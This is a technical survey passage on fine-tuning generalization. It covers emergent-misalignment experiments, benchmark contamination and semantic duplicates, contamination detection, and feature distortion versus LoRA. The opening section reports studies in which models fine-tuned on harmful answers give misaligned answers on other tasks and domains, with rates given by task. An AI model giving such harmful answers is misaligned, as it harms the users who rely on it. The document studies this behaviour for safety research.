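The training task also affected how much misalignment there was overall. These are the average rates for OLMo 3 across all 12 test combinations:

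| Fine-tuned on harmful answers in | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Tutoring | 62.7 |
| Advice | 52.3 |
| Critique | 46.7 |
| Summarization | 24.2 |
| Finance | 47.9 |
| Medicine | 46.1 |
| Sports | 45.5 |

The four tasks span 38.5 points and the three domains only 2.4.

Some prompts leave more room than others for an answer that is both harmful and coherent. A summary of a passage about mathematics, for example, is hard to make dangerous. If tasks differ in how much room their prompts leave, their results could differ for reasons unrelated to transfer. In the set of 240 prompts, each task has the same mix of prompts with low, medium and high potential for harm, and the pattern by task still appeared.

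Some individual pairs are exceptions. In a follow-up experiment, Askin and colleagues misaligned one model on medical tutoring and trained another to match its outputs. The second model gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of medical advice prompts and 45.2% of finance tutoring prompts. Changing the subject made more difference here than changing the task, because advice and tutoring are so alike.

### The synthetic world

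Nobody can say exactly how similar medicine is to finance, or advice to critique, so Askin and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could set both similarities.

The world has 64 hidden "steps" that stand for ideas. Each step can appear as any of several short strings of tokens, much as an idea can have several wordings. A domain consists of 16 steps and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A prompt is a task marker followed by a random walk of three to six steps through a domain. The task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk.

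In the main comparison, each task divides the 64 steps into two halves. The "aligned" answer is the first step in the walk that belongs to one half, and the "misaligned" answer is the first that belongs to the other. Neither is really harmful. The similarities are

domain similarity = 1 − ‖T_a − T_b‖₁ / (‖T_a‖₁ + ‖T_b‖₁)

task similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

T_a and T_b are the two domains' tables of transition probabilities, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values in a table. A and B are the halves that give the aligned answers in the two tasks. If they share 28 of their 32 steps, their union has 36 steps and the similarity is 28/36, or 0.78. The test used these values:

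| | Training | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain similarity | 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Task similarity | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Askin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on both aligned and misaligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give aligned answers everywhere. They then trained it for eight steps on misaligned answers for one task in one domain, and tested it on all 16 combinations of task and domain in the table.

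Misalignment spread further when either domain or task similarity was higher, but task similarity had the stronger effect. Much of the misalignment remained in distant domains when the task was unchanged, but it fell sharply on a new task even in similar domains. In a simpler setting with five domains and six tasks, training on one domain-task combination raised the rate of misaligned answers on that task by 84 to 93 points in every domain, including one with a similarity of only about 0.01. On the other tasks, the rate rose by about 0 to 78 points, depending on how closely the task's rule resembled the trained one.

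The two similarity scales have no common unit, so a fall of 0.2 on one isn't equivalent to the same fall on the other. A more serious problem is that every prompt starts with a cue to its task, while the model has to infer the domain from the steps. The model can therefore confine a change to one task more easily than to one domain. Real prompts often name the task ("Summarize this"), so the design isn't unrealistic, but it may exaggerate the contrast between task and domain.

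### Does this extend to accuracy?

There is good reason to doubt that skill spreads the way misalignment does. The synthetic model had learned both kinds of answer in pretraining, and eight training steps changed only which one it gave. A chat model can presumably also write bad advice on most subjects already, so a single change in which kind of answer it gives could affect all of them. But learning to give correct answers may require subject-specific facts, and knowing drug doses doesn't help with tax returns.

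The closest parallel study that measures accuracy varies the language of the text instead of its subject. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) used four multiple-choice benchmarks, each translated into the same 11 languages. They fine-tuned nine models with LoRA on one benchmark in one language at a time, with three runs per model for each benchmark-language pair, and measured the change in score on every other pair.

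| Test compared with training | Average change (points) | Tests that improved | Tests that lost at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, new language | +1.25 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| New benchmark, same language | +0.81 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| New benchmark, new language | +0.78 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Keeping the same benchmark helped more than keeping the same language, which fits the pattern for misalignment, but the difference is less than half a point. These results also don't separate the effect of subject from that of task, because a new benchmark changes the subject and style of the questions as well as the skill they test, while a new language changes neither the subject nor the layout.

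The slight average gain on other benchmarks also contrasts with the Llama-2 classifiers' near-zero scores on generation. All four benchmarks use the same answer format, so the output space hardly changed. Transfer was again asymmetric. Training on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, gave the best results on the other benchmarks, but TruthfulQA was also the most easily harmed by training on them.

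*A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the task matters. Fine-tuning on one task similar to the target gave 3% higher accuracy than fine-tuning on a dissimilar one, but the experiment didn't vary the subject independently.

The evidence mostly suggests that similarity of subject alone does not predict how well a fine-tuned model generalizes. In BOSS, topic similarity was a poor guide to accuracy, and *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.112) between how close a training set was in meaning to a test and how much it improved results on that test. Both measures of similarity are crude, so these results don't show that subject never matters.

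Fine-tuning on one task can harm another even when both rely on the same parts of the model, which complicates the idea that related tasks help each other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the internal components that matter most for each of several very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one harmed the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. Two tasks can apparently require the same components to do different things.

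On balance, the evidence suggests that a change of task usually affects accuracy more than a moderate change of subject. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on misalignment, because none of these studies measures accuracy across combinations of subjects and tasks.

### Structure in research abstracts

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) studied textual structure more directly in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*. They collected research abstracts in 13 languages and added an existing English set. The task is to label each sentence as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. To analyze transfer, they used the nine languages with enough data, including English. They fine-tuned four models on each language and tested them on the other eight, which gives 72 pairs of training and test languages.

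They defined the structural distance between two languages as the average of six measures, including the mix of labels, the length of sections, and where one section ends and the next begins. They compared the mix of labels using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Structural similarity is 1 minus the structural distance. Languages from different families often have similar structures. For example, Russian and Chinese abstracts almost never include background, and their structural similarity is 0.89.

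Structural similarity had a weak positive correlation with transfer, between 0.31 and 0.37 for the four models, which accounts for only 10% to 14% of the variation between pairs. Linguistic similarity had no consistent correlation with transfer. Models also transferred better from languages they already did well on. After the researchers controlled for this, overall structural similarity was still a significant predictor for two of the four models. The mix of labels was the most consistent predictor, remaining significant for three.

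That result may have little to do with the order of an abstract's parts. Three of the four models received each sentence on its own, so they couldn't use its position. A difference in the mix of labels, p(y), is part of what Lipton and colleagues call label shift. A model trained on Russian abstracts gets no examples of the background label. If it never uses that label on Spanish abstracts, it scores zero on one of the five classes. The study's main score, macro F1, weights the classes equally, so in that case the model can't score above 0.8.

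This might also explain why Qwen2.5 scored 0.642 when trained on Japanese and tested on Chinese, but only 0.451 when trained on Chinese and tested on Japanese. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on Chinese and testing on Indonesian, where abstracts do have background sections, gave 0.655.

Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge that they have not fully separated structure from domain. They use a single collection for each language, and the collections differ in their mix of disciplines and in editorial rules. Medical journals often require abstracts with fixed sections, so a difference in subject can look like a difference in structure. They note that Japanese and Spanish abstracts are structurally similar despite a different mix of fields, but they call this an illustrative comparison, not a controlled test. They add that the 72 pairs aren't independent, because many share a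 language, so the reported significance is probably overstated.

### What a controlled test would need

Researchers could run a controlled test on ordinary tasks by extending Askin and colleagues' grid, using correct answers instead of harmful ones and adding the form of the text as a third dimension. For example, they could take facts about medicine, finance and sports and present each set of facts as a news report, a forum post and an encyclopedia entry. The tasks could be to find a fact, to judge whether a statement follows from the text, and to choose the best summary, which would give 27 combinations of subject, form and task.

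Each combination would need its own training data, so that a hard target doesn't look like poor transfer. If B is the base model's score on the target, and ST and TT are the scores used in the target drop, then

share of the gain that transfers = (ST − B) / (TT − B)

With a base score of 40, a transferred score of 55 and a target-trained score of 60, the share is 15/20, or 75%. The researchers could then compare the average share when only the subject changes with the averages when only the form or only the task changes. The share is unreliable when the target-trained score is close to the base score, so training on the target must clearly improve the base model in every combination.

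All three tasks should at first use the same answer format, such as a choice among four options. Otherwise a change of task would also change the output space, as it did for Llama-2. The researchers could then let the model write its answers freely and measure the effect of that change separately. Prompt openings should also vary within each task, so that the model can't use them to identify the task.

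Three training runs for each of the 27 combinations would make 81 runs per base model, and testing every run on all 27 combinations would cover both directions of transfer. The hardest part would be choosing how large to make each change. Moving from cardiology to dentistry is a small change of subject, and moving from summarization to translation is a large change of task, but there is no common scale for comparing the two. Testing increasingly large changes in subject, form and task would at least show how quickly transfer declines, although any ranking of the three would hold only for the range tested.

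## Is an unseen dataset really unseen?

A model may have seen a test set's items in pretraining or an earlier round of post-training, even if the test set differs from the fine-tuning data in subject, form and task. This contamination is most obvious with exact copies, but reworded items and other items of the same kind can also raise a score.

### How far the gain spreads

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect. A model counts as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar benchmark would predict. The paper distinguishes three types of contamination by how far the gain generalizes.

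| The gain reaches | But not | Type of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the test items | Rewordings of them | Syntax-specific |
| Rewordings too | New items of the same benchmark | Sample-specific |
| New items of the same benchmark too | Other benchmarks for the same task | Benchmark-specific |
| Related benchmarks too | | None |

In the earlier example, a model is fine-tuned on product reviews and tested on labelled tweets. If the pretraining data contain the test tweets with their labels, the model can recall the labels without judging the sentiment. If they contain close rewordings, it can do much the same whenever it recognizes a tweet. If they contain only the training half of the tweet collection, no test item has leaked, but the test tweets are still in-distribution relative to the pretraining data because the same people gathered and labelled both halves in the same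 way. If the model also improves on other tweet collections, that gain isn't contamination on this definition, but it may still come from earlier training on tweets rather than from the reviews.

To measure the inflation, Dekoninck and colleagues use a second benchmark for reference. This can be a reworded version of the first, a set of new items that a language model wrote in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same task. The reference may be easier or harder than the original, so they run 20 other models on both and fit a curve H, which converts a reference score into the score that usually goes with it on the original. The inflation of a model M is then

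δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S is the score on the original benchmark and S_ref the score on the reference. In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually gets 72% there, so δ is 35 points. This is much like effective robustness with the two tests swapped, since the less familiar test now predicts the score on the familiar one.

In a test on 61 deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 89% of the syntax-specific cases and 98% of the sample-specific ones.

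Defining contamination by its effect makes it measurable without access to the training data, but blurs the line between contamination and poor generalization. A model that never saw a test item could still do unusually well on one benchmark and not on a similar one because it generalizes poorly. Dekoninck and colleagues call the benchmark-specific type the least severe and say it needs careful interpretation, because even small differences between benchmarks can affect performance.

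### Searching for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach how to solve a test item without sharing its wording. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any unbroken stretch of a binary string. One training item is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both.

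The search was possible because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They computed an embedding of every text and every test item, and compared them by cosine similarity.
2. For each test item, they kept the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets, and took either the top 100 or a random 100 of these.
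3. They had a language model judge whether each text posed the same task as the test item, posed a more general one, or supplied the key insight. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

At least one semantic duplicate was found for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

Because the judge checked up to 500 pairs per problem, even occasional false alarms could produce a "duplicate" for almost any problem. On hand-labelled MBPP pairs, the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the non-duplicates. However, false alarms can't explain most of the MBPP result, because about 90% of the problems had a duplicate even when the search kept only the closest match. The CodeForces figure depends more on checking many pairs, since only 28% of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match. But on the hand-labelled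 CodeForces pairs, the judge missed true duplicates far more often than it wrongly flagged non-duplicates.

The MBPP figure is also less alarming than it seems. One MBPP task is to find the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will include. It is hard to tell a duplicate of such a task from ordinary teaching material.

Developers usually try to remove contamination by deleting training texts that share a long run of words with a test item (13 words for GPT-3). Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters of this kind to the duplicates they had found. No filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These figures probably understate how well the filters work on raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered their training data, so the search found mainly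 what such filters miss. But better word matching would still miss many duplicates, because in 63% of the CodeForces pairs the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm.

Training data can also contain exact copies of test questions. Olmo 3's RL data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

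### Do semantic duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues then split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 with LoRA on semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Most of the duplicates were synthetic. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, for instance, the researchers kept the logic that identifies the murderer and generated a new story around it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. The researchers also tested each model on a control benchmark from a related area to see whether the gain extended beyond the original benchmark.

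| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuned on | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
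| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by over 20 points on mysteries it had never seen in any form, and fine-tuning on semantic duplicates worked as well as fine-tuning on exact copies. Fine-tuning on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates barely helped, so a similar topic isn't enough to produce the gain. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had little effect, but this is hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half the puzzles.

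Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it reaches unseen items of one benchmark but not related benchmarks. The gain on unseen items is expected because the two halves are an ordinary random split. Their more important claim is that the gain doesn't reach related benchmarks, and the evidence for it is weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only suitable control, because it tests Python programming, like MBPP, and the model already does fairly well on it. The gain was not shallow there, since training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, about twice the standard error of the difference.

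These experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally meet, so the researchers also tried a natural rate. On MBPP, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were semantic duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. They built a training set of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries. These are the accuracies on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data:

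| Model | No duplicates (%) | Semantic duplicates (%) | Exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 comes from the clean model, which got 6 points worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

Calling this rate "natural" is generous, because it comes from MBPP's simple programming tasks, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Each mystery had only four duplicates, but together they made murder mysteries 5% of the training set, which is a large share for one kind of puzzle. The experiment makes it plausible that ordinary contamination raises scores on held-out items, but how much it does so for a typical benchmark remains uncertain.

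### Practice at the test task

Practice at the kind of task a test uses can also help a model that has seen no equivalent of the test's items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. It makes models hard to compare, but they don't regard it as cheating, because developers have good reason to prepare a model for what people will ask of it.

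They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the models dated from before November 2023 and some from after, when developers had begun to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining data. To compare the two groups at equal computing power, they fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ, the newer models' average lead, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

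The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. They propose giving every model the same preparation before the test as a general correction. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the lasting solution was to let everyone train at altitude.

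Memorized test items could also have produced the lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model isn't shown a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one. Memorized questions would presumably have helped in both formats, so practice at multiple choice is the better explanation. Removing the list of options from MMLU also cut the newer models' lead there from 7 points to 1.

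The same problem affects fine-tuning studies that compare against the base model, since part of a gain may come from learning the answer format. Giving the base model practice with the format on unrelated questions would help separate that part from the rest.

The correction is imperfect because training on 600,000 mathematics problems improves a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the format. An older model may gain abilities during this training that a newer one already had. Equal scores afterwards show that the gap was easy to close, but not that the two models were equally capable before.

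The result also depends on the data used for the preparation. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one model with 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by over 16 points. Their alternative needs no training set. They first apply RL with a single solved example to teach the format, then apply RL on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

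In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. After this preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead. The method trains on the test questions, but in a check on MATH500, accuracy was almost the same on questions held out from the training. The earlier objection still applies, since the base model may have improved at mathematics during the preparation.

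### Familiar words in unfamiliar items

Even a test item with no equivalent in the training data is made up of words and phrases that occur there with varying frequency. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) used four base models with public pretraining data and counted how often each run of seven tokens in a test item occurs in those data. They scored each run from 1 to 10 by frequency and averaged the scores to measure popularity. For questions with two options, they compared the popularity of the right option with that of the wrong one. Models were more accurate when the right option was relatively popular, by up to 20% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

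They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. A language model chose the sense that fitted the context, and a program picked one of the synonyms at random. These are the results for OLMo 7B:

| Test | What the model has to do | Original (%) | With synonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 70.8 | 54.0 |
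| PIQA | Choose the physically sensible option | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom or what a word refers to | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 89.7 | 76.0 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 94.7 | 83.1 |

Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the wording they met in pretraining. The synonyms were rarer on average than the words they replaced. But a synonym can also change what a sentence means, and then a wrong answer isn't evidence that the model struggles with rare words. In the paper's own examples, "explore that museum" becomes "search that museum", and a woman is "collared" instead of "arrested".

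To check for this, they used Llama 3.1 8B to classify whether the old and new sentences meant the same, and about 95% of pairs passed. If that figure is right, altered meaning can explain only part of the loss. On PIQA, where 6% of the pairs were classified as different, it could account for at most 6 of the 15 points OLMo 7B lost. But the prompt allowed synonyms and said not to count unusual words against a sentence, so the true share of altered items may well be higher.

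LAMBADA has a further problem, because the synonym can replace the word that the model has to predict. In one example, the last word changes from "registration" to "enrollment". A model that predicts "registration" is then marked wrong, even though that word fits the passage.

Rarer wording probably explains some of the loss, but this study can't show how much. Testing synonyms that are more common than the original words would help estimate its share, because those swaps should cause little loss if rarity is the cause. Having people answer the altered questions would also help.

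### Detecting contamination from outside

When the training data are secret, researchers can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. These membership tests mostly rely on probability. A model tends to give a text it has trained on a higher probability than it otherwise would, so a simple test computes the average log-probability of the text's T tokens,

score(x) = (1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

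and classifies the text as seen if the score exceeds a threshold. Other versions average only the least likely tokens, or compare the score with another model's.

In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting data contamination and tested three of the assumptions behind the detection methods. Tests based on those assumptions did no better than guessing on data from actual pretraining sets.

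Membership tests detect a text more reliably when the model has trained on more copies of it. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model that had trained on known numbers of copies of test items. They measured how often a membership test gives a seen item a higher score than an unseen one, where guessing gives a rate of 0.5. For MMLU items, the best test's rate was 0.56 when the model had trained on one copy, 0.79 for 16 copies and 1.00 for 64 or more.

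A domain shift can make a membership test seem to work when it doesn't. Some studies used Wikipedia texts about events before a model's release as seen examples and texts about later events as unseen examples. The later texts describe new events with new names, so the model may assign them lower probability whether or not it trained on the earlier texts. Fu and colleagues warn that membership tests easily fail when seen and unseen texts differ in this way.

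OOD test sets are especially exposed to this error, because they differ from the comparison data by design. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold using product reviews and then applies it to tweets. Slang and typing errors make tweets improbable, so the test may classify them as unseen even if the model trained on every one. Sentences from templates, like those in HANS, are so predictable that the test may make the opposite mistake. (The contamination checks on OPT and OLMo2 mentioned earlier were mostly inconclusive too.)

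Comparing each item with an altered copy of itself avoids the change of domain but can introduce another bias. Replacing words with synonyms usually makes the copy's wording rarer, which lowers its probability even if the model was trained on neither version. A cleaner test compares different orders of the same items. If the published order of a benchmark is arbitrary, an uncontaminated model has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all of 99 random orders. This test can detect training on the benchmark's file, but not training on scattered items or semantic duplicates.

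### Open data, new tests and planted items

Searching the training data directly is more reliable, but it requires developers to publish them. Fu and colleagues looked at the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed the full training data. Fine-tuning data are easier to search because they are much smaller and the researchers running a study have them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning.

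Such a search does not show whether the test items were in the base model's pretraining data. Testing the base model on the same items partly solves this problem, because earlier exposure raises the scores of both the base and fine-tuned models. However, fine-tuning may also make memorized answers easier to access.

Tests written after the training data was collected rule out exact copies but not semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are continually refreshed or that draw items at random from a growing pool, though they did not test how well this works. They also recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

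Wei and colleagues propose planting test items in the training data on purpose. The developer records which items went in and how many times, and uses them to learn how a membership score relates to the probability of contamination. The corrected accuracy on n test items is then

(1/n) · Σ [c_i · q_i + (1 − c_i) · y_i]

Here y_i is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 if not, c_i is the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and q_i is the probability, estimated from another model's answers, that a clean model would have got it right. For example, if c_i is 0.9, q_i is 0.4 and the model gets the item right, the item counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

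The test of the formula used pairs of models trained identically, except that one model's data included test items. The formula should correct that model's score to match the clean model's. In each simulated MMLU test, 30% of the items were contaminated.

| Contaminated items | Typical error without correction (points) | With correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
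| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when heavy contamination affects items at random. With one copy per item it doesn't help, but the inflation is small. It makes the estimate much worse when the contaminated items are easy, because the clean model would have got them right and there is little inflation to subtract. When the contaminated items are hard, it removes only about half of the error. A developer therefore needs some idea of which items are likely to have leaked.

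Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the membership score, although estimating what a clean model would answer took several hundred. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as items from the benchmark itself, so a developer could prepare for tests that don't exist yet. But the developer has to plant the items before training, and the simulations cover only exact copies. Membership scores depend on wording, so the method would probably miss most of the inflation from semantic duplicates.

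## Does changing fewer weights, or none, help a model transfer?

Much of what a fine-tuned model uses on unfamiliar data comes from pretraining, so overwriting it during fine-tuning could do harm. Developers can limit the change by training only some weights, averaging the new weights with the old ones, or leaving the weights alone and putting the examples in the prompt. Most studies of these methods test whether a model keeps its old abilities, and far fewer test whether a newly taught skill carries over to new data.

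### The feature-distortion argument

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how training every weight can lower OOD accuracy. They divide a classifier into two parts. Most of the network turns an input x into features, which are numbers that describe it, and an output layer turns the features into an answer. In their simplified version, both parts are linear:

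f(x) = v · Bx

B is the pretrained part and v is the output layer, which is new and starts with random values or zeros. If the model makes an error e = y − f(x) on a training input x, gradient descent changes B by a multiple of e · v · xᵀ. The features of any other input u then move by an amount proportional to

e · v · (x · u)

The argument follows from this formula.

1. The new output layer gives wrong answers at first, so e is large and the pretrained features get large updates early in training.
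2. The updates change the features of training inputs and of inputs that resemble them. If u has nothing in common with the training inputs, x · u is zero and its features stay as they were.
3. Meanwhile v adapts to the changed features.
4. On unfamiliar inputs, the model combines the adapted v with the old features, and the two no longer match.

In an invented example, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is always x₁ + x₂. The pretrained model already computes the right feature, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂, so the output layer only has to multiply it by 1. The only training input is (1, 0). Training on it can change the feature's weight on x₁ but not on x₂, because x₂ is zero in that input.

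| Output layer starts at | Output layer ends at | Weight on x₁ ends at | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer is 1 in both of the last two columns. All three models fit the training data perfectly, but only the one whose output layer started at the right value is correct on the unfamiliar input.

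Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting, this error persists throughout training if the pretrained features are good and the test inputs differ enough from the training inputs. Neither stopping early nor using a very low learning rate (the size of each training step) removes it. They propose training the output layer first, with all other weights frozen, and then training all the weights. The training errors are small by then, so the features change little.

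They tested this on ten distribution shifts, with these average accuracies:

| Weights trained | In-distribution (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

All ten shifts are between sets of images, such as from sketches to photographs. Training only the output layer scored seven points higher on average than full fine-tuning, but most of that advantage comes from three test sets. It did worse than full fine-tuning on the two test sets that closely imitate the training data.

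There is some evidence from text in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024), which used RoBERTa on 13 classification datasets, including the sentiment sets from BOSS. Tomihari and Sato report that training the output layer first improved results both in and out of distribution. They suggest this also works because the output layer's weights grow during the first stage, so a smaller change in the features is then enough to change the answer. On RTE, the overall size of these weights rose from 0.8 to 31.

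*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) gives weaker evidence that training fewer weights helps transfer than its headline result suggests. On hand-labelled tweets, GPT-2 scored 86.3% with only a new output layer trained and 84.1% with all its weights trained. But the output layer was trained on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets, while full fine-tuning used 20,000 tweets labelled by their emoticons. A fairer comparison is with the fully fine-tuned model after a fresh output layer has been trained on the same 300 tweets. That model scored 84.7%, and the remaining gap of 1.6 points is hardly larger than its standard error.

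### Why the argument is weaker for current language models

Kumar and colleagues' argument depends on fine-tuning starting with a bad output layer, but current language models rarely need a new one. A developer can write an NLI item as text, ending with a question such as "Yes or No?", and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two words. The layer that predicts words comes from pretraining and already works with the features, so the first errors and the updates they cause are usually smaller. Kumar and colleagues note that fine-tuning may not harm OOD performance if the output layer starts out perfect.

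Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on 16 RTE examples, either reusing the word-prediction layer or adding a random one. Reusing the layer gave better results overall, which agrees with the advantage Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) offer a possible explanation in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. When a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word, training often behaves as if the model were linear in its weights around their starting values, which suggests that its features change little.

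The distortion theory can also describe fine-tuning poorly when the output layer is pretrained. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, starting from an output layer built with CLIP's own text encoder. The features of shifted images changed at least as much as those of familiar images, although the theory predicts that they change less.

Fine-tuning a language model can still be harmful. If the developer asks for answers in an invented code, the early errors will be large even with the original output layer. Long training can also change the features a great deal, even when the early errors are small.

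### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In practice, LoRA scales the product BA before adding it to the frozen matrix W:

W_tuned = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B, and α is a number the developer chooses. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the base model. BA can alter a layer's output in only r independent directions, or 16 out of 4,096 in the earlier example. It can still alter the output a lot in those directions, so training fewer weights doesn't guarantee a smaller change.

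The usual view that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which trained Llama-2 7B on programming and mathematics and tested it on unrelated common-sense and science questions. After training on programming instructions, the model scored 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 55.9% with full fine-tuning.

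*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. Among RoBERTa models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with LoRA still forgot less than those trained with full fine-tuning. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, and fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also increased forgetting, without changing performance on the new task.

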